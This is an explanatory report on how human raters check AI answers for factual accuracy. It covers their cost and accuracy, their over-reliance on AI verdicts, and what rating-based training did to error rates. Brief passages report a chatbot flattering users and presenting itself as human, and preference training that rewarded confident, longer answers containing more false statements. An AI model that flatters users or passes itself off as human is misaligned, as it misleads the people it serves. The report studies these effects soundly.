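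Some expert work can also be reused for more than one answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors sometimes write scoring guides, which developers use to teach models and evaluate their responses. A guide that takes an expert a day to write may cost little per answer if software can apply it to thousands of them. Writing full answers costs more per item. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* mentions at least 300 people who earned $100 an hour for answers that took about two hours each, or roughly $200 per question.

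The workforce is large but mostly part-time. According to an undated Ben's Bites summary of a Financial Times profile, Mercor pays about 30,000 experts a total of about $2 million a day, at an average of $95 an hour. These figures imply about 21,000 hours of work a day, or 42 minutes per expert. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Investors evidently expect demand for this work to continue, although Mercor also sells testing and training services to ordinary companies.

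Checking all 512,000 answers in the illustration at $4 each would cost about as much as Mercor pays out in a day. The largest developers could therefore afford this for an important training run, if they could find enough checkers at FActScore's rates. At $95 an hour, the same 76,800 hours would cost $7.3 million. Checking would still delay every training step, however much the checkers were paid.

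Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI also uses hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. The internal documents Cox saw concerned flattery and the chatbot's habit of presenting itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it too uses human review to improve its models. Neither account includes how much time reviewers spend checking facts.

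### Checking the checkers

A developer that pays for human ratings also has to check their quality. Nakano and colleagues gave each candidate a paid trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to all labellers. At ten minutes per task, this took each person about 17 hours. On comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. The project paid labellers by the hour rather than by the task, so they had no financial reason to rush.

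Such close supervision is harder with a large workforce. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 people, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Companies supplying the contractors had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work, and one contractor said this happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately takes anyone it catches off the project.

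Other contractors check whether raters are using AI to do their work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern of a person's work. Warning signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and tasks finished unusually quickly. Reviewers must not tell a suspect which signs they noticed, since that would make later cheating harder to spot. They also may not use AI, even to correct their grammar. This checking adds paid hours without producing new ratings, and a reviewer may still mistake a fast worker with a plain style for a cheat.

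A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. A calculation suggests that this may be right if such raters are rare. Suppose careful raters identify the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time. If 5% of ratings are random instead, the share of correct labels falls to 78.5%. If that 5% comes from people who always pick the answer they think is worse, it falls to 77%. If 30% of ratings are random, it falls to 71%.

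Raters who secretly use AI may do more harm than raters who click at random. Random choices favour no particular kind of answer, so across thousands of comparisons they mostly weaken the signal. A chatbot's errors are more consistent. If many raters use the same chatbot and it repeats a common myth, their labels will all favour answers containing that myth, and the reward model can learn to favour them too. Adding a second rater who uses the same chatbot would not help. The developer would also be paying human wages for judgements it could have bought directly from the chatbot for much less.

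404 Media reported on rating in general, where a contractor often records little more than a score or a choice between two answers. Fact-checking can give a reviewer more to inspect. If a developer asks checkers to record the passage that proves each supported claim, a reviewer can confirm those labels quickly. But when a checker rejects a claim because the source does not mention it, there is no passage to record, and a reviewer would have to repeat the search to find out whether the checker had searched at all.

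## How often are raters right, and does AI assistance help them?

Ordinary paid raters who can search the web judge about three in four factual sentences correctly, and practice can raise that to more than four in five. Raters tend to get the same sentences wrong, which limits how much majority votes help. AI assistance can help inexperienced raters if it gives them evidence to read. If it also gives them a verdict and the reasons for it, they often accept the verdict even when it is wrong.

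### Human raters and an automated fact-checker

The most detailed measurements come from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took real conversations with Gemini from late 2023 and early 2024, split the answers into sentences, and set aside 1,918 of them as a test set. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that certain elements act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the standard for scoring everyone else.

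The researchers then recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. They had selected this pool for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Each person read the whole conversation, researched the chosen sentence online and picked a label such as "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed". The analysis treated unsupported and disputed sentences as inaccurate, and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

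Individual ratings matched the standard 75.1% of the time.

The study's automated fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on worked examples from skilled human fact-checkers. For each claim in a sentence, it selected word-for-word quotations from its search results, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results, leaving about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. That verdict matched the standard 87.7% of the time.

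That figure already benefits from a vote among many runs, so it is fairer to compare it with a vote among people. Each sentence had 5.5 human ratings on average, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time, still seven percentage points below the AI.

### Why majority votes help so little

If raters made their mistakes independently, the vote would have done much better. Suppose five people judge a sentence, each has a 75% chance of being right, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

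$$P = \binom{5}{3}(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5$$

The three terms, 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237, add up to 0.897, so five independent raters would reach about 90%. An appendix to the paper by Jain and colleagues gives the observed figure as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both are below 90%. Three independent raters would reach 84%.

Raters can make the same mistake because they share a misconception or click on the same misleading search result. Their errors also fall on the same sentences when some sentences are much harder than others. Suppose each rater has an 87.5% chance of being right on four-fifths of sentences and a 25% chance on the rest. The average rater is still right 75% of the time, but a majority vote of five raters gets 98% of the easy sentences right and only 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 81%. On the hard sentences, adding raters makes the majority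 more likely to be wrong.

The scoring rules probably also explain part of the shortfall. Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "inaccurate", and some sentences had fewer than five ratings.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They asked people from Prolific's pool of fact-checkers to answer questions themselves, using the internet if they wished. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with known answers, individuals were right 79.8% of the time and majorities 81.7%. A majority of three people with the same individual accuracy would have been right 89% of the time if their errors had been independent.

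Voting helped more on FACTS Search, whose questions often require several searches. Individuals got 58.5% right and majorities 69.4%. People wrote their answers in their own words, so those who were wrong could give many different answers, and two people who agreed were more likely to be right. When raters can only choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", those who are wrong about an item all choose the same label.

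A developer who pays five people to rate every sentence therefore gets much less information than five independent opinions would provide. If the raters fail on the same hard sentences, the developer may do better to spend the money on finding those sentences and giving people longer to check them.

### Mistakes and debatable claims

Careful raters can also disagree. Min and colleagues had two people check each biography in a sample. The pairs agreed on 96% of claims in biographies by InstructGPT, 90% in those by ChatGPT and 88% in those by PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

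The researchers then sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Different interpretations of the facts | 21% | Whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, "was a producer" |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Whether Boseman "became an African American pioneer" |
| Likely, but not stated outright | 16% | Whether the cricketer Jack Leach has "since" joined the England team, when the start date is unclear |
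| How strict to be | 11% | Whether a building was Edmonton's first with a green certificate, when Wikipedia calls it the first with the gold level |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Whether Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009 |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| A checker's mistake | 21% | One checker missed that Leach bats left-handed, which appears in a table on the England team's page |

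The first four rows add up to about 70%. In these cases, checkers could read the same passage with equal care and still choose different labels. More training or pay would not settle whether one music video makes someone a producer. The developer would have to write a rule for such cases, and raters who followed it would agree because of the rule.

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were plain mistakes. Since checkers disagreed on roughly 9% of claims, these mistakes affected about 2% of all claims. The true rate is higher, because this count misses cases where both checkers made the same mistake. Min and colleagues also examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that checkers had marked "not supported" and found that three of the labels were wrong, usually because the supporting fact was on a Wikipedia page other than the person's own.

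Agreement rates can overstate or understate raters' accuracy. Two checkers who agree on 91% of yes-or-no questions are each right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent, but could be right much less often if they tend to make the same mistakes. Biographies are also a favourable case, since they consist mostly of names, dates and jobs. Min and colleagues chose them partly because few of the claims are debatable, and expected more disagreement in other fields.

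### How confident wording hides errors

Some errors are more likely than others to be missed by every rater. Hosking and colleagues instructed a model to write cautiously or assertively, then checked about 60 texts per style themselves to measure how many errors crowdworkers missed. The table shows the percentage of texts, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

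| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers noticed that these texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. In the assertive texts, crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate.

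The researchers' own figures are rough because there were so few texts per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. Hosking and colleagues do not claim their labels are unbiased, since they knew what they were testing, but they had no obvious reason to invent errors.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for marking every kind of error in a pair of texts. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is enough time to read both texts and look up perhaps one doubtful fact. When a text is assertive, it is harder to tell which fact to check.

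Another test in the same study showed that raters' overall impression of an answer affects how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. Raters marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although being off topic does not make an answer's facts less true. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then assumed that it contained errors. Raters also agreed less about factual accuracy than about any other kind of error, with an agreement score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for refusals, which are easy to spot, was 0.94.

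A reward model trained on ratings with these biases can learn to prefer a confident tone.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Although the AI beat the human majority overall, Jain and colleagues found that it did worse than people on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. They measured confidence as the share of the AI's runs that agreed, so if 24 of 40 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 60%. This measure was a good guide to how often the AI was right.

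The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62%, and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority there produced about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised accuracy on the whole test from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The saving in labour is larger than the gain in accuracy. People had to rate only 15% of the sentences, and the result was almost nine points better than having them rate everything. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which tends to inflate it. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

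### Evidence helps, but verdicts mislead

Jain and colleagues next tried to improve people's accuracy on the 280 hard sentences by showing them some of the AI's work. This could easily have lowered their accuracy, because the AI was less accurate than they were. The researchers divided new sessions among ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

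The table compares three of the groups. It gives the accuracy of individual ratings, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

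(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right, but when it was wrong they were right less than half the time. This is over-reliance, which means trusting a tool when you would have done better without it. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall improvement was too small to rule out chance.

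When an AI gives a rater a verdict with reasons, the verdict looks complete. The rater can accept it in seconds, but rejecting it requires finding the flaw in the AI's argument. A list of quotations leaves the decision to the rater. It can also help when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the quotations may still be accurate and relevant.

When the AI was wrong, showing raters its verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but showing the verdict with the AI's confidence did. This is surprising, since the stated confidence on these sentences was low and should have warned raters. Perhaps any supporting detail, even a low confidence score, made the verdict look more considered.

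Warnings in the instructions and on the screen that the AI could be wrong did not prevent over-reliance either. In a further test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Unassisted raters then did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on it as heavily as before.

One group saw two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and the other for "inaccurate". These raters no longer over-relied on the AI, but they no longer benefited from it either, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people working alone. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as in the next longest version, so many may have ignored the arguments.

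Every form of AI assistance increased the time raters spent on each sentence. Raters who saw the search results or quotations took much longer, perhaps because they opened the linked pages. This evidence improved the ratings, but the developer had to pay raters for more hours.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). They gave 162 people AI-written answers to questions about three science articles and made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an explanation written by a language model.

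| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from each group's acceptance rates and overall accuracy. Overall accuracy was 80.8% with explanations and 85.7% with the full article, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with explanations missed errors, but their overall accuracy obscures this because they accepted almost every correct answer. That is a poor result for a developer who wants to find false statements.

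Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that the model would check whether the answer was correct. A model that was free to disagree would have misled people less often. Even so, the results fit earlier research on automation, which Irons and colleagues used to explain them. That research found that software that gathers information usually helps people, while software that recommends a decision makes them less attentive and less familiar with the details.

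*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that participants in an AI-assisted fact-checking experiment gave evidence more weight than anything else, whether or not they also had an explanation.

### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by giving the 280 hard sentences to people who saw the AI's evidence and taking a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of those sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted vote in the first experiment. But people who had taken part before could join this session, so the raters also had more practice.

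A later round of experiments suggests that practice accounted for much of the improvement. By then, the same pool of raters had done more fact-checking for this study and for other teams. Individual raters working without assistance matched the standard 82.7% of the time on the full test, up from 75.1%, though some of that rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

On the 280 hard sentences, individual practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without AI assistance. Newer raters had needed the AI's evidence to reach 73.3%. Giving practised raters the evidence did not significantly improve their accuracy, presumably because they could now find good sources without it. When they answered the hard sentences by majority vote and the AI handled the rest, combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

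Showing practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so raters who are right 74% of the time lose accuracy by copying it, unless they can tell which of its verdicts to trust.

A developer therefore can't test an assistant once and assume the result will last. Showing a new group of raters evidence without verdicts raised their accuracy on hard sentences by about six points. Training the raters helped about as much, without slowing them down on every sentence they rated afterwards.

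### When the AI is much stronger

The AI in the Google DeepMind study used a 2024 model. People had less to contribute in the 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues, which compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model answered 98.3% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, against 81.7% for the human majority, and 86.7% of FACTS Search questions, against 69.4%.

Xu and colleagues then sent people the questions the model was least confident about, leaving out SimpleQA Verified because there was almost nothing left to improve. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3% across the other eight datasets, which included reading comprehension and expert-level science as well as factual questions. The gain amounts to about four more correct answers out of 952, far too few to distinguish from chance.

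On 8.9% of questions the human majority was right and the model wrong, so sending exactly those questions to people could have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The model's confidence did not identify them, because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Xu and colleagues had asked the model to state its confidence, while Jain and colleagues had measured agreement among repeated runs, and the two studies also used different models and tasks. With either measure, handing doubtful cases to people works only if confidence is lower on the cases the AI is more likely to get wrong.

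In another test, people saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least certain about, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. With this help, their accuracy on these questions was 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%.

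### Who checks the standard?

All of the Google DeepMind figures measure agreement with labels that people made. If a label is wrong, a rater who gives the correct answer is marked wrong. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels and found them very accurate, but did not publish an error rate.

A simple formula shows how much such mistakes could matter. If the standard is wrong on a share $e$ of sentences, a rater is truly right on a share $a$, and their errors are independent, then the measured accuracy is

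$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the reference labels are wrong, the AI's measured accuracy of 87.7% corresponds to a true accuracy of 91.9%, and the individual raters' 75.1% corresponds to 77.9%. This correction slightly widens the AI's lead, so independent errors in the labels cannot explain it.

Shared errors are a more serious concern, especially on the 280 hard sentences. If the trained raters and the ordinary ones shared a misconception, the study would count the ordinary raters as right and an AI that found the truth as wrong. Some of the human advantage on those sentences could come from this, but the study has no independent check that would show how much.

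People got only about 80% of SimpleQA Verified's questions right, even though the questions have short answers that are hard to dispute. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to fully explain the modest accuracy of ordinary raters in the Google DeepMind study.

Researchers can also build a standard without asking anyone to judge open questions. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) introduced errors, such as a reversed cause and effect, into sentences from long AI-written research reports. They mixed these with a smaller number of sentences they had confirmed against a cited source, and hid both among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking. Each specialist had published in the field and had picked the reports they felt most confident about. They knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

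The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. Four-fifths of these claims contained a planted error, so the result mostly reflects how often experts miss a subtle error in a long technical text. They might do better on an ordinary mix of claims, but the result still undermines the assumption that hiring experts is enough to produce a reliable standard.

Huang and colleagues then had an AI check the same claims and asked the specialists to settle any disagreements, changing a label only if the AI had the stronger evidence. After three rounds with increasingly capable AI systems, the labels were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. Familiarity probably also helped, because the specialists repeatedly reread the same reports.

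AI verdicts with reasons sometimes misled these specialists, so this result only appears to contradict the finding that AI verdicts mislead people. On 16.1% of the hidden claims, the specialist had been right and the AI was wrong. The specialist switched to the wrong answer in about one in six of those cases, or about 3% of all the hidden claims. Specialists corrected their own mistakes far more often, on 22.4% of all the hidden claims.

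They may have resisted better than the Prolific raters because they knew the subject, because the AI systems were more accurate on these claims than the Google DeepMind model was on its 280 hardest sentences, and because they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which answering first reduced over-reliance, but they did not test this themselves.

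Disagreements between people and AI can also expose errors in older datasets. Huang and colleagues ran their automated fact-checker on Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims with human labels, and it agreed with 82.0% of the labels. After a blind review of disputed cases, they estimated its accuracy at 93.0%, because many of the disputed labels were wrong or the claims were ambiguous. However, the review could only raise the score, because it covered only disagreements and so missed any mistakes that the original labeller and the AI shared.

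## How much has training on human ratings reduced factual errors?

Human ratings have made language models better at rejecting common misconceptions and at supporting their answers with quotations. They have done less to improve the accuracy of facts that a model recalls from memory, and ordinary preference training can increase the number of false statements in long answers. Many published improvements also partly reflect web search, imitation of human-written answers or abstention. The experiments that best separate these effects date from 2021 to 2024, so their error rates are out of date, but their comparisons between training stages are still useful.

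### Staying within a supplied text

Ouyang and colleagues reported that on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, labellers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. These are shares of answers, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with ten.

It would be a mistake to credit the ratings with this improvement. Before the reward model played any part, InstructGPT had learned to imitate example answers that contractors wrote. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022, gives a separate figure for a model that had only this imitation training. The hallucination rate was 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after imitation and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The last figure is lower than the 21% in the paper, perhaps because the paper pooled models of three sizes.)

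Imitation alone therefore reduced hallucinations more than the whole procedure did. The model that also learned from ratings made things up more than twice as often as the one that only imitated, but labellers still preferred its answers overall. This is consistent with the instructions for the training data, which put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

GPT-3 was also easy to beat. It had not learned to follow instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that test prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. A model that continues an article instead of summarising it will add a lot of information that is not in the article.

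The hallucination rate covers only summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text, a small part of what people used the model for. These tasks made up about 9% of the prompts in the reward model's data. The rate does not cover open questions, which the model had to answer from memory and which made up 12%.

### Correcting errors in image descriptions

A model that describes images has a similar task, because its answers must match the picture. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct such a model's answers instead of ranking them. The starting model, Muffin, described about 1,400 images or answered questions about them. Annotators rewrote the false parts, such as an object that was not in the picture or the wrong time on a clock. The answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections.

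The original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair. Nearly all the words outside the correction are the same in both. Two independently written descriptions differ in length, tone and wording as well as accuracy, so a model trained on a ranking of them may learn one of those other differences instead.

Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimisation that gives the corrected words more weight. It scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

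$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i \; + \; \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ and $\gamma$ is a number above 1. $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer answers from getting higher scores. Take an answer of 60 tokens with six corrected. If $\gamma$ were 5, the six tokens would carry 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

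People then judged the answers to 146 test prompts:

| Answers containing | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---:|---:|
| A false object | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| A false position | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| A false number | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Any hallucination | 74.7% | 55.5% |

The headline reduction of 34.8% matches the relative fall in false objects. Hallucinations of all kinds fell by 26% in relative terms, and more than half of the answers still contained at least one. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers.

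The model achieved this without describing less, as its score for informativeness, judged by GPT-4, rose from 33.4 to 40.0. But the corrections account for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on an existing set of human-labelled questions about images, and stopped cropping the training images because cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions. They found that both changes made the model more trustworthy.

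### Common misconceptions

Training on human ratings has worked better on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because they believe a myth. Graders record whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model that never answers could score 100% for truth.

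In OpenAI's announcement, GPT-3 scored 22.4%, the model with imitation training scored 20.6%, and InstructGPT scored 41.3%. Imitation made almost no difference, and training on ratings doubled the score. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. But the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

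OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, the previous model, but did much better after fine-tuning with human ratings. OpenAI did not check the fine-tuning data for TruthfulQA questions, whose presence could have inflated the result. The fine-tuning also used rewards from GPT-4 itself, which graded answers against written rules, though mainly to teach the model which requests to refuse.

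OpenAI gave a possible explanation for these gains when it announced InstructGPT. It wrote that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, so it could teach GPT-3 little that was new and instead "unlocks" abilities the model already had. A pretrained model has probably read both the superstition about mirrors and its debunking. Raters who prefer the debunking can change which one the model repeats, but their ratings can't help it recall a birthday that was never in the training text.

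Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 on both measures. On a question about breaking a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people. WebGPT got a question about wishes wrong, answering that the power of thought can make them come true.

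However, WebGPT could search the web, while GPT-3 answered from memory. Nakano and colleagues attributed the improvement to WebGPT's tendency to use reliable sources, which came partly from their instructions to labellers and partly from filtering by the Bing search engine. The grading also differed, with people grading WebGPT and software grading GPT-3. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers counted as true.

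GopherCite had search and human ratings too, but did badly. Menick and colleagues tested a version that used imitation and best-of-16 sampling, without reinforcement learning, and compared it with Gopher, the model they had started from:

| TruthfulQA | Gopher | GopherCite |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| True and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| Plausible and supported | not measured | 59.3% |

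GopherCite answered almost every question, so it did not get the credit that Gopher got for uninformative replies. The two models gave answers that were both true and informative at nearly the same rate. At least 37% of GopherCite's answers were rated plausible and supported but were not true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The task makes such answers likely, because GopherCite had to include a quote and few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings.

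WebGPT may have done better because its labellers rated the reliability of sources, or because its human-written examples included answers that avoided answering the question. Nobody tested how much either difference mattered.

### What ratings add to search

Comparing models that use the same search tool separates the effect of ratings from that of search. WebGPT compared its models with one that had only imitated people using the browser. Raters preferred answers from reinforcement learning 58% of the time and answers from best-of-64 sampling 68% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.32 and 0.75, so best-of-64 sampling raised the score more than twice as much as reinforcement learning.

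Matching the gain from reinforcement learning by training on more human demonstrations would have been expensive. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13. If that trend had continued, nearly six times as many would have been needed.

These are overall preferences, and factual support was the labellers' most important criterion but not their only one. The advantage of reinforcement learning was originally much larger, but it shrank considerably when the researchers tuned the imitation model carefully. Other comparisons may exaggerate the value of ratings if their starting model was carelessly tuned.

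Labellers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and rated the two about equal for factual accuracy. Nakano and colleagues took the 56% preference as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates the demonstrators would not normally be expected to beat them. They also believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, partly because search, rather than human rating, had reduced hallucinations in earlier research. They did not test this belief directly because labellers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot.

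GopherCite's results are easier to interpret because raters judged the quotation given with each answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by their quotations. The factual questions came from Google searches, and the explanatory ones from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Method | 115 factual questions | 121 explanatory questions |
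|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Reinforcement learning added about ten percentage points, or 12 good answers, on each set of questions. With so few questions, the margins of error are seven to eight points either way, but the gain is more convincing because it appeared on both sets. Choosing the best of 64 answers added much more, almost 30 points on the factual questions. That brought GopherCite close to the 83.5% score that raters gave the human answers and passages from the original dataset.

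Reinforcement learning made the best-of-64 result slightly worse on the factual questions. Menick and colleagues suspected that it had made the model's answers more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. It still helped on explanatory questions, possibly because they had used a larger share of those questions in the reinforcement learning stage.

The imitation model learned only from answers that raters had approved, so it can't serve as a baseline without ratings. The closest thing to one is the original Gopher with search results and a few examples in its prompt, combined with software that picked supporting sentences by matching words and kept one of eight attempts. This system reached 42.1% on the explanatory questions, which is more than the imitation model scored with a single answer and only about four points less than the model with reinforcement learning scored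 with a single answer.

When the researchers restricted the imitation model to Wikipedia, its single answers to factual questions improved from 50.4% to 58.3%, but its best-of-64 result fell from 80.0% to 74.8%. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them. If they are real, the wider web seems to have supplied both worse and better pages, and the reward model could pick out the better ones.

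### What abstention adds

GopherCite's accuracy rose to 90% on factual questions and 80% on explanatory ones when it declined to answer about 30% of them. The system only withheld the answers with the lowest reward-model scores, so the answers it did give were no better than before.

If GopherCite answers all of a set of 100 factual questions, 80 answers are good and 20 are bad. If it declines 30 of the questions, it gives about 63 good answers and seven bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers and withholds 17 good ones. Declining is therefore worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than about 1.3 times (17/13) as much harm as a good answer does good.

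On 100 explanatory questions, the same policy withholds 19 bad answers and 11 good ones, so it is worth using if $c$ is above about 0.6. The reward model made more mistakes worth catching on these questions.

Human ratings contributed to this because they were used to train the reward model, whose scores were used to decide which questions to decline. Those scores were a better guide for that decision than the probabilities the answering model assigned to its own text. But published accuracies of 90% and 80% are comparable only if both systems attempt the same share of questions.

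### Facts recalled from memory

Training on human ratings has a weaker record of reducing errors when a model must answer without a source. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before fine-tuning on human ratings and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

In the same report, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on nine internal tests of factual accuracy, which used questions designed to cause errors. This difference does not measure the effect of human feedback, because both models had received it and GPT-4 also had different pretraining.

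Exams test whether a model can pick the right option, but not how many false statements it makes when it writes freely. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Several versions of the model wrote biographies of the 183 people that Min and colleagues used for FActScore, and software checked the claims.

| Version of Llama 2 | Factual precision | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
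|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After imitating human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After imitation and preference training | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Each stage of the researchers' training made the biographies more informative but less accurate. Imitation added 5.8 correct facts and 13.3 wrong ones, and preference training added another 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong. In both cases only about 30% of the net additional facts were right, compared with 53% of the pretrained model's facts. Whether the trained models look better than the pretrained one therefore depends on whether a reader counts correct facts or errors.

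A program that compared answers to general requests rated the version with preference training more helpful than the version trained only by imitation 73% of the time. The version with preference training also made more false statements, and its biographies were about 22% longer.

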